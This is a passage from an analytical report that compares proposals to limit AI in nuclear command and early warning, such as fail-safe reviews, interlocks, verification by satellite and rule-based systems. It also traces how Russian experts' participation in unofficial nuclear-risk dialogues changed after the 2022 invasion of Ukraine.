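Daley also shows that deciding what counts as "verifiable" is partly a political judgment. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate. Lin asks for high confidence, but a government could settle for less.

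Inspections have stopped even for weapons that inspectors can count. The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*.

### Where to start

Some experts would start with a political declaration. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group after the Geneva roundtables, proposes that the P5 jointly pledge to keep humans responsible for nuclear decisions and for the systems that support and communicate them. The UN Security Council could then endorse the pledge. The two organisations concede that transparency about algorithms may be "utopian" for now.

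Lin would start with what each state can do alone. Governments have a selfish reason to restrain their own AI, since faulty warning software endangers them too. Experts at a Washington roundtable in February 2026 discussed similar steps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) took from the roundtable the idea of a special testing regime for nuclear-related AI, which would examine both whether the software works and how people and software perform together. The organisers of the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project plan to draw up a menu of specific safeguards, try them in exercises about American forces, and then ask experts on other countries' forces whether the safeguards would work for those forces.

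Others want binding limits. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for a formal ban on AI making launch decisions, even under human oversight. It also calls for either a ban or tight technical restrictions on AI that advises on nuclear strategy. Kimball would ideally like a binding agreement on human control, and wants military officials to report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations and submit to independent audits.

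These positions differ mostly over what should come first. A July 2026 commentary from the European Leadership Network takes the Nobel laureates' call for a treaty seriously, but argues that states could meanwhile share their principles on human control and notify one another of exercises involving autonomous systems. Pugwash expects several layers of rules, some binding and some voluntary, because AI is a general-purpose technology developed largely by private companies.

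The table compares the main proposals. The objections are not always ones that participants raised.

| Proposal | Proposed by | What a state would do | Could others check? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews | Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2024; Su and colleagues, 2025 | Search its own nuclear systems for dangerous failures | Only that a review took place | The findings stay secret |
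| Audits | Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2024 | Regularly inspect AI in nuclear command | No | The state marks its own work |
| Test standards | Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2024 | Agree how to test AI for nuclear command | The standards, but not the results | Real nuclear crises provide little test data |
| AI terms in the P5 glossary | Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2024 | Agree definitions | Yes | It limits nothing |
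| Channel for malfunctions | Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2024; Su and colleagues, 2025 | Tell rivals quickly when AI goes wrong | They can test that someone answers | A message may reveal a weakness, or be a lie |
| No automatic pre-emption | Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2024 | Build no AI that could start a strike because it predicts an attack | No | The same software could advise or act |
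| Joint safety research and limits on nuclear AI | SIPRI, 2020 | Work with rivals on AI safety and agree concrete limits | The research, but few of the limits | Research may improve a rival's weapons |
| Ban on autonomous nuclear weapons | Su and colleagues, 2025 | Keep nuclear weapons off autonomous vehicles | Partly, because vehicles are visible | Russia is developing Poseidon |
| National standards and a "kill switch" | Su and colleagues, 2025 | Regulate nuclear-related AI strictly and build in a way to shut it down | No | An enemy might trigger the switch |
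| Rules of behaviour | Su and colleagues, 2025 | Follow agreed procedures when AI-enabled forces meet | Often | Much of what AI does is invisible |
| Authentication and interlocks | Pugwash, 2026 | Prove that orders and data are genuine, and physically or digitally block unsafe actions | Not without access | They may delay a genuine order |
| No silent software updates | Pugwash, 2026 | Restrict unannounced changes to software | No | Urgent security repairs may have to wait |
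| No attacks on command systems | Pugwash, 2026 | Stay out of rivals' nuclear command | Only after finding an intruder | Spying can look like preparation for attack |
| Binding ban on AI launch decisions | *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, 2025 | Accept a legal prohibition | No | A breach could stay hidden |

The glossary is the easiest item to check, but it doesn't restrain anyone. Of the measures that would, rules of behaviour look most promising, because a navy can see an uncrewed boat cross an agreed line whatever software is steering it. Su and colleagues take as models the Soviet–American agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities. But one of their examples of destabilising conduct is a test by Australia, Britain and the United States of algorithms that process sonar data to track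 Chinese submarines. China could not observe that processing, just as it could not inspect American warning software.

Pugwash's interlocks and update rules are engineering measures that one country could adopt immediately. An interlock blocks an action until a separate condition is met, as when a microwave oven won't start with its door open. Unannounced updates are a particular problem with AI because a new version of a model may not have passed any of the tests that led commanders to trust the old one.

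### Neural networks and rule-based AI

The most radical item from Geneva is the observation that militaries should not use neural networks at all, and especially not in nuclear systems.

In a rule-based system, people write the rules. An engineer might specify that an alarm sounds if a satellite detects a hot plume and a radar then finds an object on a ballistic path. If the alarm is false, somebody can trace which condition triggered it. A neural network instead learns from examples that its developers feed it. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers, called parameters, until the network's outputs fit the examples. Those numbers hold everything the network has learned, and Lin explains that people generally can't translate them into rules they understand.

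The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's reasons are that neural networks are unpredictable, "non-deterministic" and unsafe in war. Non-determinism, where the same input can produce different outputs, is the weakest reason. Chatbots' answers vary largely because they pick at random among likely words, and engineers can turn off most of this randomness. Unpredictability is more serious. A network that has labelled a million images correctly can still fail on one that differs in a way no tester thought of, and a nuclear crisis would produce many unfamiliar signals.

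The Geneva text accepts rule-based AI, such as that used in route planners, for decision support, provided leaders can compare its output with other sources. Conventional software needs that check too, because Lin's "test tape" problem really occurred in an American command computer in November 1979. Rule-based systems make it easier to find an error and prove that a repair works, but they are poor at recognising a camouflaged launcher in a photograph, which is a large part of why armed forces wanted neural networks.

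The Strategic Foresight Group, one of the Geneva convenors, does not seem to have insisted on the ban. Its framework with the Future of Life Institute, which came from the same series of meetings and is dated two days before the Geneva summary, allows "probabilistic AI" to detect threats if there is a second source of information. That term would normally include neural networks. The framework also recommends backup algorithms trained on different data, which would make little sense if trained systems were expected to disappear from nuclear command.

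A general military ban has become less realistic since then, because governments would now have to give up AI they rely on, with no way of knowing whether their rivals had done the same. The Pentagon adopted an "AI-First" strategy in January 2026, and Scharre and Depp report that it used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran. They think nuclear uses are a lower priority for the Pentagon, although it is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command. The more than 60 participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable assumed that AI was already in parts of the nuclear enterprise and saw little use in a debate between "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" camps.

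A narrower ban is still worth considering. Checking the code on a launch order is a simple task with a right answer, so rules can do it and a neural network would add only risk. Early warning is a harder case, because learned systems may be better at picking a faint signal out of noise. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes a compromise under discussion in the civil nuclear industry, in which rule-based layers or physics models corroborate the AI's output. In a warning centre, a network could flag a possible launch and a physics program could then check whether the object was moving as a missile must. This would catch a network that mistook a bright cloud for a rocket, but not the simulated attack on the 1979 tape, because a good simulation obeys the laws of physics.

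### What a fail-safe review examines

*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces the nuclear use of "fail-safe" to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. Bombers could take off on an alert but would not continue to their targets without a specific order, so a bomber whose radio failed would return home instead of starting a war.

In a fail-safe review, a state checks its own weapons, command systems and staff procedures for anything that could lead to mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* lists typical safeguards, including coded locks called permissive action links, physical switches that prevent detonation, and a rule that no single person can launch or detonate a weapon. Where AI is involved, the European Leadership Network wants reviewers to test whether someone could corrupt the data or outputs, whether responsibility is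 clear, and whether people can interrupt an automated process. For example, reviewers might feed false radar tracks into a warning system during a drill to see whether the officers on duty notice and which of them is allowed to switch the system off.

The United States is the only country known to have carried out comprehensive reviews. An independent commission with access to classified information did the first in 1990–92, and the Navy later added coded control devices to its submarines' Trident missiles. Congress ordered another review in December 2021, and reviewers finished it in 2024. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the results, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative says Congress has been briefed. Neither source describes the findings.

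A Russian or Chinese planner therefore learns that the United States looked for flaws, and roughly what kind, but not what it found or fixed. Publishing everything would be reckless, because a list of unrepaired flaws would help an attacker. France takes a middle course. Its defence code sets out how the state controls its nuclear weapons, including how it separates the people who secure them from those who would carry out an order, and the government reports to parliament on the system. Berghofer suggests that France and Britain should describe their safeguards in papers for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though she acknowledges that Russia and China might not reciprocate.

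If Russia finds and repairs a fault that could have launched a missile by mistake, Americans are safer whether or not Moscow tells them. Few other proposals in the table would benefit rivals who were told nothing, and this is the best argument for starting with this one. A state also needs nobody's permission to do it.

However, the reviews do little about the fear that dominates Russian and Chinese writing. Even if Washington tested its own warning system carefully, Beijing would worry just as much about American software that searches for mobile launchers. The 1990–92 commission also had to consider whether American forces would carry out an authorised order promptly, so a review can make an arsenal more usable as well as safer.

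Support for fail-safe reviews now extends beyond the West. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and the European Leadership Network have held workshops with partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain, according to the Asia-Pacific network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. The workshops produced agreed summaries, which are better evidence of the participants' views than the Geneva text. Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, co-signed a 2023 appeal for such reviews, but the Asia-Pacific network lists no workshop with a Russian partner.

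### Promises nobody can check

An unverified norm, of the kind Pugwash wants governments to agree on early, can still give an official who opposes a risky purchase something to cite, and can damage a government politically if it later breaks its word. Agreement will be harder once several states have built a system and trained people to use it.

Critics reply that such promises may give false reassurance. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, warn that without supporting benchmarks and rules, commitments to human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety". The Biological Weapons Convention, the obvious precedent, has no formal verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that it has been "notoriously violated". The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining.

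Su and colleagues report a different objection from some officials of countries without nuclear weapons, who fear that a norm of human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. These officials' doubts led the United States to leave the principle out of the updated version of its 2023 political declaration on military AI.

The danger of a false promise depends on what a government would do differently if it believed it. If China believes that no American machine can order a launch, it will probably keep its forces much as they are, so it loses little if the promise is false. If China believes a promise that the United States won't use AI to find its missiles, it might build fewer of them or stop moving them around. It could then lose its deterrent if the promise is false. Unverified norms are therefore reasonable for the launch decision and for attacks on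 command systems, provided nobody relaxes their defences, but they are a poor way to protect a second-strike capability.

UNIDIR (2025) describes demonstrative verification, an approach between a bare promise and an inspection. A state makes a commitment, publishes how it will show that it is complying, and lets others check with widely available tools such as commercial satellites. This works far better for silos than for software. It might work for some physical safeguards. For example, a state could show visitors a switch that cuts the launch circuit and still keep its code secret, though the visitors would have to trust that there was no second circuit.

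### Using AI to verify other limits

AI may be more useful for verifying limits on missiles than inspectors will be for verifying limits on AI. The Geneva experts thought AI could help detect nuclear tests, and Pugwash's experts added that it could combine evidence from many sources and help track items in custody.

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes how American and Russian nuclear forces might be monitored without on-site inspections. Satellites would count silos, submarines in port, bombers at their bases and mobile launchers in their garrisons. Software would help detect and classify aircraft in optical images and in radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud. The two states would cooperate by opening silo doors as a satellite passed, or by painting codes on launchers and bombers. They could also uncover the top of a missile so that the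 other side could count its warheads. Satellite images could not distinguish real warheads from decoys, but the count would set an upper limit on the number of real ones.

The precedent is SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the US Senate never ratified. Both sides still observed it until 1986, relying largely on satellites and other intelligence. Morić and Korda wrote before New START expired and wanted to preserve its limits. Washington and Moscow would now have to agree on limits again before they could check each other's compliance.

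Software that counts a rival's launchers can also help to target them. Pugwash's participants warned that AI surveillance might expose vulnerable forces and encourage states to hide them. The danger depends on how many launchers can be located at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite has a 5% chance of spotting a given hidden launcher on each pass, and that the passes are independent. After 100 passes, the chance of having seen it at least once is over 99%, which is enough to catch a cheat. But an attacker needs to know where every launcher is at the same moment, and the chance of finding all ten launchers in a group on one pass is practically zero.

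If AI raises the chance of detection on each pass from 5% to 80%, the inspector needs only three passes, instead of about 90, to reach a 99% chance. This saves time, but an inspector could usually have waited. The attacker's chance of finding all ten at once rises to about 11%, so beyond a certain point, better detection helps the attacker more than the inspector.

States could reduce the risk by counting launchers only in their garrisons, at agreed times, and exchanging totals instead of images. Daley calls a similar requirement "filterability", meaning that monitors can confirm compliance without collecting other information, and the inspected state can check what they kept. He admits that this can't limit what intelligence agencies work out from other sources, and that better software may later extract more from stored data. The painted codes, for example, stop an inspector counting a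 launcher twice but might also help an enemy to follow it. Bombers are no easier to monitor, because Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases gave Russia good reason to put its bombers under shelters, where satellites could no longer count them.

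## How the Ukraine war changed Russian participation

Few of these measures would achieve much without Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than any other country. Russian experts regularly attended unofficial nuclear talks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Afterwards they largely disappeared from one prominent group, remained members of another, at least nominally, and first joined a third in March 2023.

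### Before the invasion

Russians attended all four of SIPRI's workshops on AI and nuclear risk, and Topychkanov, then on SIPRI's staff, edited the South Asian volume. Another Russian scholar, Vladimir Baranovsky, sat on SIPRI's governing board at the time. The series ended before the war, when SIPRI finished the project in June 2020. The EastWest Institute, which co-hosted the New York workshop, closed in early 2021 for unrelated reasons.

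Russians had more say in the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, an informal circle of former ministers, generals and diplomats. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), the Moscow think tank that sent three people to SIPRI's Beijing workshop, ran it with the European Leadership Network, the Munich Security Conference and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. RIAC's president, the former foreign minister Igor Ivanov, was one of the group's five leaders. In June 2021, eight months before the invasion, the group published *Advancing Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Region*, whose signatories included Ivanov and a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. The paper warned that AI combined with very fast weapons might remove people from decisions about how to respond to an attack. It also proposed a centre where American, Russian and NATO staff would share early-warning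 data.

*Kremlin Censors Independent Voices on Foreign Affairs* (Kimball, 2022) describes a dialogue on avoiding a military clash between NATO and Russia. Adam Thomson of the European Leadership Network chaired it with Sergey Rogov and Alexey Gromyko, two senior figures from the Russian Academy of Sciences.

The other was the Deep Cuts Commission, which brings together German, Russian and American arms control experts. In February 2022 it published *Defusing the Ukraine Crisis through Arms Control, Transparency and Risk Reduction*, which called for NATO and Russia to brief each other immediately on their nuclear postures and to allow visits to missile defence sites in Romania and Poland and to two Russian missile sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., German, Russian Experts Outline Plan for Defusing Russia-NATO Crisis*, the experts warned of a "disastrous war" that diplomacy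 could still prevent. Russia invaded the same month. The commission had practical proposals and support from experts in all three countries, but it had no visible effect on Russia's decision to invade.

### Two groups after February 2022

The Euro-Atlantic group lists its signatories by country, so it is possible to follow the Russians from one statement to the next.

| Statement | Russian co-convener | Signatories listed under Russia | Signatories listed under Ukraine |
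|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Igor Ivanov | 4 | 2 |
| February 2023 | Igor Ivanov | 1 | 0 |
| February 2024 | None | 2 | 0 |
| February 2025 | None | 1 | 2 |
| February 2026 (two statements) | None | 1, as "Russia/Greece" | 2 |

All four Russians who signed in 2021 held posts at RIAC, so the group had depended on one institute for all its Russian participants. Ivanov stayed on for at least the first year of the war and signed the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Advancing Global Nuclear “Fail-Safe”* (2023). When the group announced it, it stressed that its leaders came from across the region, "including Russia and the US", though Ivanov was the only Russian among them.

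Ivanov and RIAC were no longer involved by the time the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group published *Shrinking the Zone of Confrontation and Competition* (2024). The group gave no reason in the statement. Canada had sanctioned RIAC the previous September, and this may have been the reason, but Canadian law does not bind the group's American, British and German leaders. RIAC may equally have chosen to leave.

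The two Russians who signed in 2024 worked outside Russia's policy institutes. Nikita Gryazin worked for the European Leadership Network, and Aleksandra Khramova for a Ukrainian education centre in Greece. Neither is likely to have a former foreign minister's access to the Russian government, though both may follow the Russian debate closely. By 2026 the group listed Gryazin under the United Kingdom.

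Meanwhile, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group turned to Asia. Its *Three Essential Steps for Reversing the Slide to Nuclear War* (2025) has Chinese and Indian signatories and argues that dialogue on nuclear risk must now be global. A year later, the group and four other organisations, including the Grandview Institution in China, published *Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use of a Nuclear Weapon* (2026), which warns that AI in attack warning and decision-making could make nuclear use more likely. It has 75 signatories, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. They include a retired commander of India's nuclear forces and a former Pakistani army chief, but nobody from a Russian institute. The signatories asked the P5, which includes Russia, to consider a joint statement on fail-safe measures, but they had nobody who could explain the idea in Moscow.

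The European Leadership Network's web page on the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group is out of date. It still names Ivanov and RIAC as leaders, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative's website lists five co-conveners, all from the United States, Britain or Germany.

The Deep Cuts Commission kept its Russian members, at least formally. In August 2022 it took part in the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IFSH, the Hamburg peace institute associated with the project, still called it trilateral. The commission later began a new cycle of work, under Tobias Fella, on how to advance arms control amid great-power competition. Its membership page, updated since June 2025, lists four researchers at IMEMO, the Moscow institute where Topychkanov works, along with an academic in St Petersburg, a Kommersant journalist and Victor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's Strategic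 Rocket Forces. This Russian group is stronger in nuclear expertise than the Euro-Atlantic group's was even in 2021.

However, a membership list does not show when the members last met in person. The Deep Cuts Commission was still publishing in December 2025, when its *Future Formats of Arms Control* (2025) described how hard it had become to keep arms control separate from other disputes. This shows that the project is still active, but not that Esin or the IMEMO researchers are taking part in it.

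### The Normandy P5 Initiative

The Normandy P5 Initiative, which held the Geneva roundtables on AI and nuclear command, provides the clearest record of Russians missing one meeting and attending a later one. Its convenors are the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. They took the idea from the Normandy Manifesto for World Peace, which Nobel Peace laureates and social thinkers issued in June 2019. The French region of Normandy supported the project and hosted its first roundtable. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation provided long-term funding.

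The convenors date the Initiative to 2021, but Covid-19 and then the war delayed the first roundtable. In June and August 2022 they consulted the P5's disarmament diplomats in Geneva, including Russia's Andrey Belousov (not the economist who became defence minister in 2024). The Strategic Foresight Group's *Consultations with P5 Disarmament Ambassadors* (2022) records that communication among the five had broken down since February. France, Britain and the United States had just condemned Russia at the treaty review, and China had condemned the United States. All five diplomats still wanted to revive the official P5 dialogue once circumstances allowed.

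The convenors sensibly concluded from this that private experts could start on AI immediately, whereas officials would have to deal with doctrine and general risk reduction first and might not reach new technologies for a long time.

The first roundtable took place in Caen on 22 September 2022, without Russian participants. According to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on Global Security and Catastrophic Risks* (2022), the war "made it impossible to invite experts from Russia", so experts from China, France, Britain and the United States met as the "P4". The convenors did not explain why it was impossible. The French hosts may have objected, other guests may have refused to come, or the convenors may have thought it indecent to invite Russians seven months into the invasion. The roundtable coincided with a public peace forum in the region, which would have made a Russian delegation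 especially awkward.

Thomas Greminger, the Geneva Centre's director, told the roundtable's participants that the nuclear danger came partly from Putin's implicit threats, and that AI was reducing the human role in the chain of command. No Russian was there to dispute the first point or say whether the second was true of Russia. One of the roundtable's key messages was that it is important to revive dialogue among the P5.

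Russians first took part on 16–17 March 2023, when the convenors moved the talks to Geneva. The Swiss foreign ministry supported the meeting, and the convenors spoke to Belousov and his American counterpart, Bruce Turner, beforehand. The Strategic Foresight Group's *P5 Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) calls it a "rare meeting of experts from the P5 countries in person". The timing was bad, because Putin had announced less than four weeks earlier that Russia was suspending New START. The experts discussed no first use, taking warheads off alert and giving notice of missile launches, and paid particular attention to AI and cyber threats.

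The conversation with Belousov may have been as important as the Swiss venue. A Moscow academic who goes abroad to discuss nuclear weapons with Americans takes less risk if Russia's diplomats already know about the meeting. The conversation may also have made the Russians more careful, since they could expect those diplomats to ask about the meeting afterward.

Experts from all five countries met in Geneva again on 11–13 December 2023 and held a separate session on AI in nuclear command. According to the convenors' summary, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts' Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023), participants welcomed five working-level meetings on doctrine, risk reduction and other treaty matters over the previous twelve months. Official contact had therefore resumed at a low level, and the Initiative was not the only place where Russians and Americans could discuss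 nuclear risk. But the participants had to ask for AI to go on the official agenda, so the experts were discussing it before the officials were.

The convenors then devoted their 2024 work to AI and held an online meeting on 24 June. Russian experts probably attended, since the Geneva Centre for Security Policy describes the Initiative as a dialogue with experts from all five countries, but it does not list that meeting's participants.

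The December 2024 roundtable was broader. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) mentions political leaders, military officials, strategists and AI specialists from the P5 countries, which suggests it was closer to Track 1.5 than to an academic seminar. (It gives the dates as 4–6 December, while the Geneva Centre for Security Policy gives 5–6 December.) By the convenors' count, this was their fourth in-person roundtable, and Russians had attended three of the four.

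Russians attended three meetings in 21 months, a respectable record for wartime, but the record does not show what they did with what they heard. The account of the March 2023 meeting describes the participants as "leading arms control experts" without naming them or their institutes. The talks with Belousov show that Russia's diplomats knew about the Initiative and had a chance to comment, but there is no evidence that he took its ideas back to Moscow.

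The December 2024 roundtable appears to be the last on record. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy ran another expert meeting on AI in December 2025, but it was between Americans and Chinese and covered nuclear energy, not weapons, according to the Centre's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026).

### What keeps Russians away

Attributing a Russian expert's absence to the war is too vague, because the organiser may have chosen not to invite them, a funder may have forbidden the invitation, a consulate may have refused a visa, or the expert may have been afraid to come.

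European research bodies often cut ties with Russian institutions but not with individual researchers. On 2 March 2022, the European Commission announced that it would start no new cooperation projects with Russian entities (Killeen, *Europe Cuts Ties With Russian Researchers, EU Suspends Funding*). Later that month, many universities were advising their researchers to keep up personal contacts (Moran 2022, *Europe cutting research links with Russia, Belarus over Ukraine war*). ZOiS, a Berlin centre for East European studies, suspended cooperation with Russian state institutions but let its researchers continue to work with individual Russians as far as possible (ZOiS 2022).

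The distinction between individuals and their institutions works well enough for a historian with a co-author in Moscow, but less well for nuclear talks. Russian nuclear experts are valuable partly because those at state institutes are more likely to brief officials. If organisers invite them only in a personal capacity, the talks still benefit from their knowledge but may lose some access to officials.

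American government funding had similar limits. In its *Guidance on Scientific and Technological Cooperation with the Russian Federation* (2022), the Biden White House set out to wind down research ties with Russian state-affiliated institutions. That seems to cover IMEMO, although a seminar on nuclear policy may not count as scientific research. In practice, American funding did not completely exclude Russians. The State Department sponsored the European Leadership Network's project on AI, which commissioned a paper on Russian thinking and included experts from all five states in its second workshop.

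Sanctions go further, because they can make it illegal to pay for somebody's flight. The Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations* (2023) dates one set of Canadian sanctions to 20 September 2023. Ukrainska Pravda's *Canada sanctions 63 Russian individuals and organisations* (2023) lists RIAC, the foreign ministry's university MGIMO, the Higher School of Economics, the Valdai Discussion Club and the Council for Foreign and Defence Policy among the targets. Many of the Russians whom Western organisers used to invite have links to one of these bodies. A Canadian foundation that paid RIAC to send a speaker would probably now break the law. An American or Swiss foundation would not break Canadian law, but its lawyers might still advise against the payment.

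Travel to Europe became harder for Russians, but not impossible. Direct flights between Russia and most of Europe stopped within days of the invasion. Ten days before the Caen roundtable, the European Union suspended an agreement that had made visas cheaper and quicker for Russians, and since November 2025 most Russians can get only single-entry visas. Yet Russians reached Geneva six months after Caen, and Switzerland belongs to the same Schengen visa area as France. Unless French consulates were much stricter than Swiss ones, visas alone are unlikely to have made the invitations to Caen "impossible".

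Russians who attend these meetings also face legal risks at home. Since 2015 prosecutors have been able to declare a foreign organisation "undesirable". Courts can then fine a Russian who takes part in its activities, and a repeat offence is a crime. A separate law, which parliament broadened in 2022, lets the justice ministry label people "foreign agents" if it thinks they are under foreign influence, even if they have received no foreign money. Anyone given the label has reporting duties and is barred from many public jobs. Both laws are vague enough to worry an expert who has accepted a plane ticket from a Western institute, though it is not established that either law kept any particular expert away.

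Separately from these laws, Russia's justice ministry revoked the licences of 15 international organisations on 8 April 2022, as Kimball reports. They included Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. This shut their Russian offices but did not by itself make them "undesirable". The Carnegie Endowment, whose Moscow centre had been a meeting place for arms control specialists, is a different organisation from the Carnegie Corporation, which paid for SIPRI's workshops.

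### What a Russian expert can still say

The most damaging change may be that some Russian participants lost their official advisory roles, which attendance lists don't show. On 3 March 2022 more than 100 experts, including 23 Russians, used the NATO–Russia dialogue to call for an unconditional ceasefire and an end to threatening nuclear rhetoric. On 28 March Putin removed four of those Russians, including the dialogue's Russian chairs, Rogov and Gromyko, from the 152-member scientific council that advises Russia's Security Council. The Security Council's staff told Kommersant that the change was meant to "update" the advisory group, and Gromyko said nobody had told him why he was removed.

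Before this, Rogov and Gromyko were close to ideal Track 2 participants, because they could talk with Americans and also advise the Russian state. The decree seemed to punish them for speaking out, and it took away some of their access. Other Russians could see that speaking out was risky. That March Russia had also made it a crime to oppose the war in public.

The fear spread well beyond security policy. Russian scientists interviewed for a Moscow Times article on permafrost research wanted anonymity because of wartime censorship laws (Koralova, 2024). People who study missile warning have more reason to be nervous than people who study permafrost. The Chatham House Rule offers them little protection if another Russian participant reports to someone at home.

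Less candour makes reassurance less informative. To use invented numbers, suppose an American thinks there is a 70% chance that a Russian expert believes Russia's warning software is safe. An expert who believes this will always say so. If an expert with doubts would have voiced them half the time before the war, and otherwise said the software was safe, hearing "it is safe" would have raised the American's estimate to about 82%. If an expert with doubts now voices them only one time in ten, the same words raise it to only about 72%. Criticism, however, deserves more attention in 2026 than it would have in 2018, because a Russian who criticises his own country's systems is now taking a risk.

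### Papers, screens and other cities

Organisers who could not bring Russians to their usual venues had other ways to hear from them. The smallest change was to meet in Geneva. Switzerland had adopted the European Union's sanctions, and Moscow had complained that it was no longer neutral, but Russian diplomats still worked at the UN in Geneva, so a visiting Russian expert did not stand out.

Commissioning a paper requires no travel. The European Leadership Network's November 2023 bibliography covers Russian military journals, whose contributors might never have come to a Western workshop even in peacetime. It also proposes "fear-mapping", in which states list their worst fears about AI and nuclear command, analyse each one and ask how to prevent it. Readers can't ask a paper follow-up questions, though, and the bibliography itself recommends that states meet regularly and try to bring AI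 practitioners with them.

Participants in online sessions can ask questions and don't need visas, but the format is poorly suited to candid discussion. Nobody can be sure who is listening or recording, and there are no coffee breaks where experts can talk privately. The Normandy convenors held an online session in June 2024 and went back to meeting in person that December.

Meetings could also be held in countries that had not joined the sanctions. Turkey, for example, lets Russians in without a visa and kept its direct flights to Russia. In January 2025, twenty people met in Istanbul to discuss NATO-Russia relations, among other subjects, according to Pugwash's *Istanbul workshop on Nuclear Risk Reduction Dialogue* (2025). Istanbul would have been convenient for Russians, but Pugwash does not give the participants' nationalities.

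The Center for International Strategic Studies' *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Emerging Technologies* lists 24 panel speakers at the conference in Islamabad, five of them from institutions in Russia. That is more experts from Russian institutions than the Euro-Atlantic group has listed in all its statements since the invasion. They spoke alongside Western colleagues. Topychkanov, now representing IMEMO and Moscow State University, shared a session with Saltini and Rickli, and people from SIPRI and UNIDIR spoke on other panels.

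The drawback is that the host sets the subject. The Pakistani organisers gave India a good deal of attention, and a Russian and an American who wanted to discuss their countries' early-warning systems might have had to do it between sessions. Conference speeches are also public, and so is The Trialogue, a podcast on which the Moscow editor Fyodor Lukyanov discussed the end of New START. Lukyanov called himself "just an irresponsible academic" and thought Moscow's position was more flexible than in 2022 or 2023. His view is useful to know, but he was choosing his words for a public audience.

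### The argument over inviting them

Supporters of dialogue were making their case before the invasion. In 2021 the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group complained that diplomacy had become "a reward, not a tool". In 2024 it added that Cold War governments used crisis talks to manage dangerous military activity from day to day rather than to send political signals. On this view, inviting Russians also protects Americans and Europeans, who would die too in a nuclear war that began with a misreading, and misreadings are more likely when relations are bad.

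AI strengthens this argument somewhat. Satellites can't show what software a Russian warning centre uses or how far its officers trust it. Foreigners outside the intelligence services can learn about such things mainly by reading Russian journals and talking to Russians.

One argument against including Russian institutions is that a university that publicly backs the war can use a seat at a respectable conference to suggest that it has lost nothing by doing so. Early in the war, the Russian Union of Rectors published a statement supporting the invasion. The IREG Observatory, an association concerned with university rankings, suspended MGIMO, the nuclear university MEPhI and other signatories. Research Professional News' *European Strategy Forum on Research Infrastructures says disruption of ties is “difficult” but necessary* reports that Academia Europaea suspended the rector of Moscow State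 University for the same reason. Neither body was dealing with nuclear talks, but the argument applies to them too.

The rectors' statement also shows the risk of judging people by their employer. MGIMO signed it, but Alexander Nikitin, who ran a research centre there, signed the appeal for a ceasefire and was one of the four whom Putin removed from the scientific council. A ban on MGIMO staff would have excluded Nikitin, the kind of Russian whom Western organisers should want to hear.

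Critics can also argue that Russia will exploit the talks. The Atlantic Council's *Adversary at the Table* (2026), which is about official negotiations, warns Washington against treating good relations as an end in themselves. The Deep Cuts Commission acknowledges that Russia has used arms control to send signals and try to influence American policy. In a closed seminar, a Russian guest might describe nuclear dangers mainly to frighten Europeans out of arming Ukraine. Organisers can't prevent this, but experienced participants should be able to recognise it. An exaggerated threat is also at least evidence of what Moscow wants them to believe.

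The absence of Ukrainians is harder to excuse. A P5 format excludes them, although Putin's nuclear threats since 2022 have been largely about their country. The Euro-Atlantic group faced this problem even before the full-scale invasion. In February 2020 it published twelve steps towards security in Ukraine, with RIAC as one of its sponsors, and Ukrainian and American critics objected that the plan favoured Moscow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative responded with a fact sheet explaining the plan's origins and the group's intentions. Two Ukrainians have signed each of the group's statements since 2025, but by then the group no longer included any Moscow institute.

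The better policy is probably to invite individual Russians to technical discussions of AI and warning systems, where their knowledge is hard to replace, and to discuss the war only if Ukrainians are present. This would not satisfy anyone who thinks inviting Russians is wrong, and it assumes that the Russians who come can say something useful.

Governments have since weakened the case for academics to avoid their Russian counterparts by dealing with Russia directly themselves. On the day New START expired in February 2026, the American military announced that it was restoring a direct channel to Russia's armed forces, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and Russia agree to restart military communications*. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen that November.

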